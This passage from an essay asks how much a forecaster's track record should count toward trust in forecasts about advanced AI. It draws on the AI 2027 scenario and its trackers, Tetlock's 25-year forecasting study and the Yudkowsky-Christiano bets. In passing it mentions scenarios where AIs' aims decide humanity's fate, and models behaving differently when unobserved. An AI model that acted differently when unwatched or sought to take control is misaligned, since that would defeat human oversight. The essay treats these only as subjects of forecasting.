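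Even in August, the three forecasters' dates were far apart. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was November 2027, and he gave it an 80% chance of arriving between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's median was January 2030, but his 80% range extended to October 2070. That range is so wide that little in the next few years could refute his forecast.

Outsiders have also begun to check the scenario. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* gives each prediction a page with the evidence for and against it, and one of six grades. The later parts of the scenario, in which the AIs' aims decide what happens to humanity, must for now get the lowest grade, "Not Yet Testable".

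### Forecasts beyond ten years

Forecasts of the distant future ought to offer a better comparison, but few good records exist. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence about forecasts of at least ten years and concluded that we can learn little from past exercises. Many of the forecasts were too vague to grade. For example, one from 1964 was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. It is unclear whether a chess computer would count, or a program that did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else.

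Other forecasts were clear, but nobody had collected the data needed to check them. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities or had much incentive to be accurate. Researchers often had no simple rule to compare the forecasts with, so a good score might only have meant that the questions were easy. Even when one method did better than another, the studies seldom showed why. Muehlhauser was also unsure how far results about one kind of question apply to another. Most of the questions in the Good Judgment Project, the large tournament that made superforecasters famous, had deadlines between one and six months away.

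Better evidence came later. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock had asked small groups of forecasters about events up to 25 years ahead, and by 2022 the answers were known. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, report how 47 forecasters did on two subjects: which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons, and which would have their borders changed by war, negotiation or secession. These are their average Brier scores, where lower is better:

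| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: same probability for every country | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: same probability for every case | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The "same probability" rows use the share of cases in which a change happened. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so it is impressive that both groups beat those rows over 25 years. Knowledge of the subject helped a great deal with nuclear weapons but not at all with borders. Nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't, while the other forecasters gave 52% and 13%.

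So some forecasts remain useful for 25 years. But Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and they describe the questions as easy and the period as calm. The forecasters could also study decades of nuclear programmes and border disputes. A world with superhuman AI would probably change quickly, and forecasters have no past cases of it to study.

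The 1997 group also answered a question that more closely resembles the ones about AI catastrophe. They estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat:

| | Within 10 years | Within 25 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Others | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

No such attack occurred in the first 25 years, so the specialists have the better record. That record makes hardly any difference for the next 75 years, because the two groups' forecasts for that period are nearly the same. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear attack had occurred between 1997 and 2007, the same forecasts would have given the specialists a worse Brier score than the others, 0.85 compared with 0.73.

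### How far the credit carries

A person who was right about AI over the past three years deserves some extra trust about the next three. Tetlock and colleagues argue that giving good forecasters no extra weight assumes complete certainty that some sudden break has destroyed the value of their record. The record deserves the most weight when the same theory produced both the earlier success and the new forecast. For example, someone may have predicted high test scores because they expected larger models and longer training to keep working. That theory also bears on when AI will automate research. If the results of 2025 were twice as probable under it as under a rival theory, its odds relative to the rival should double, and the dates it implies become more credible too.

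Selection weakens this argument. If a thousand people each make five predictions that have a 50% chance of coming true, about 31 will get all five right by luck, and people will share those posts afterwards. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario was much more detailed than five coin tosses, so luck probably doesn't explain all of its success, but people talk about it because its predictions turned out well.

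*AI 2027* is fairer evidence. Kokotajlo was already known for his first scenario when he published this one, so readers didn't single it out afterwards for being accurate. Progress at 65% to 90% of the predicted pace is a good result for such a detailed scenario, and far closer than Simon came. But the test has covered less than two years, and the forecasters graded it themselves.

A forecaster who habitually expects rapid progress can also seem insightful when progress is rapid. On the tournament's climate questions, experts also expected more from their own field, and they were wrong. To tell insight from optimism, we have to check whether a forecaster also predicted what would go slowly. *AI 2027* has a mixed record, since it was too optimistic about SWE-bench and roughly right about revenue.

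Good short-term predictions justify even less added trust in a forecaster's views on the effects of AI than in their views on what AI will be able to do. Suppose an observer thinks a forecaster has a 50% chance of understanding AI progress, and raises this to 80% after several good predictions. Suppose also that someone who understands AI progress has a 30% chance of being right about the world after superhuman AI, and someone who doesn't has a 20% chance. The observer's trust in the forecaster's view of that world should then rise from 25% to 28%. The increase depends on the gap between 30% and 20%, which the observer can't estimate from a record of predicting test scores.

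The most direct evidence comes from the tournament, where participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks. The most accurate forecasters disagreed about the future in much the same way as everyone else. But a weak connection would be hard to detect with few questions and a fairly narrow spread of ability, and questions that come due in 2030 may reveal one. For now, nobody can settle the dispute about extinction by checking who has scored best. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk had the same problem. Most of its participants were superforecasters or specialists, and their estimates still differed more than a hundredfold.

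Years without a catastrophe can't settle the question either. Suppose one person thinks AI has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another thinks the chance is 1%. Ten years without a catastrophe have a probability of 99% on the first view and 90% on the second, so they favour the first by only about 1.1 to 1. The argument that pessimists have been wrong every year so far rests on evidence of roughly this strength, and the evidence is no stronger if they expected the danger to begin only with superhuman AI.

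Yudkowsky's success likewise doesn't show that a superhuman AI would kill everyone, which he also believes. It shows only that an Olympiad gold medal, which was more likely on his view of AI progress than on Christiano's, was won. The two men looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, since such an event would clearly count against his view, but they found no clean disagreement that would be settled "before the end of days". Christiano offered a bet on whether the economy would grow by more than 10% a year for four years in a row before 2045. He admitted that Yudkowsky could hardly win it before 2045 unless the world was ending.

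*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in 2024. His claim that AI will do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 is still open. He also predicted an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029, and superintelligence that gives its owner a decisive advantage in the 2030s. The scorecard marks both "Pending" and lists no evidence about either. If his other predictions score well, that would be a reason to take his dates seriously, but a much weaker reason to accept what he expects superintelligence to do.

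Forecasts about consequences can also build a track record, but only if they concern events that come soon. Kokotajlo predicted a wave of propaganda and was wrong, although he was broadly right about the technology. Simon's chess forecast shows a similar gap between predicting a capability and predicting its consequences. Deep Blue could only play chess, although many people had expected a machine that could beat the world champion to be generally intelligent. A forecaster who had correctly predicted how new AI models would behave when nobody was watching, or how governments would respond to them, would have a more relevant record than one who had predicted their test scores. Nobody yet has a long record of that kind, and it would still come from a world in which people could switch the models off.
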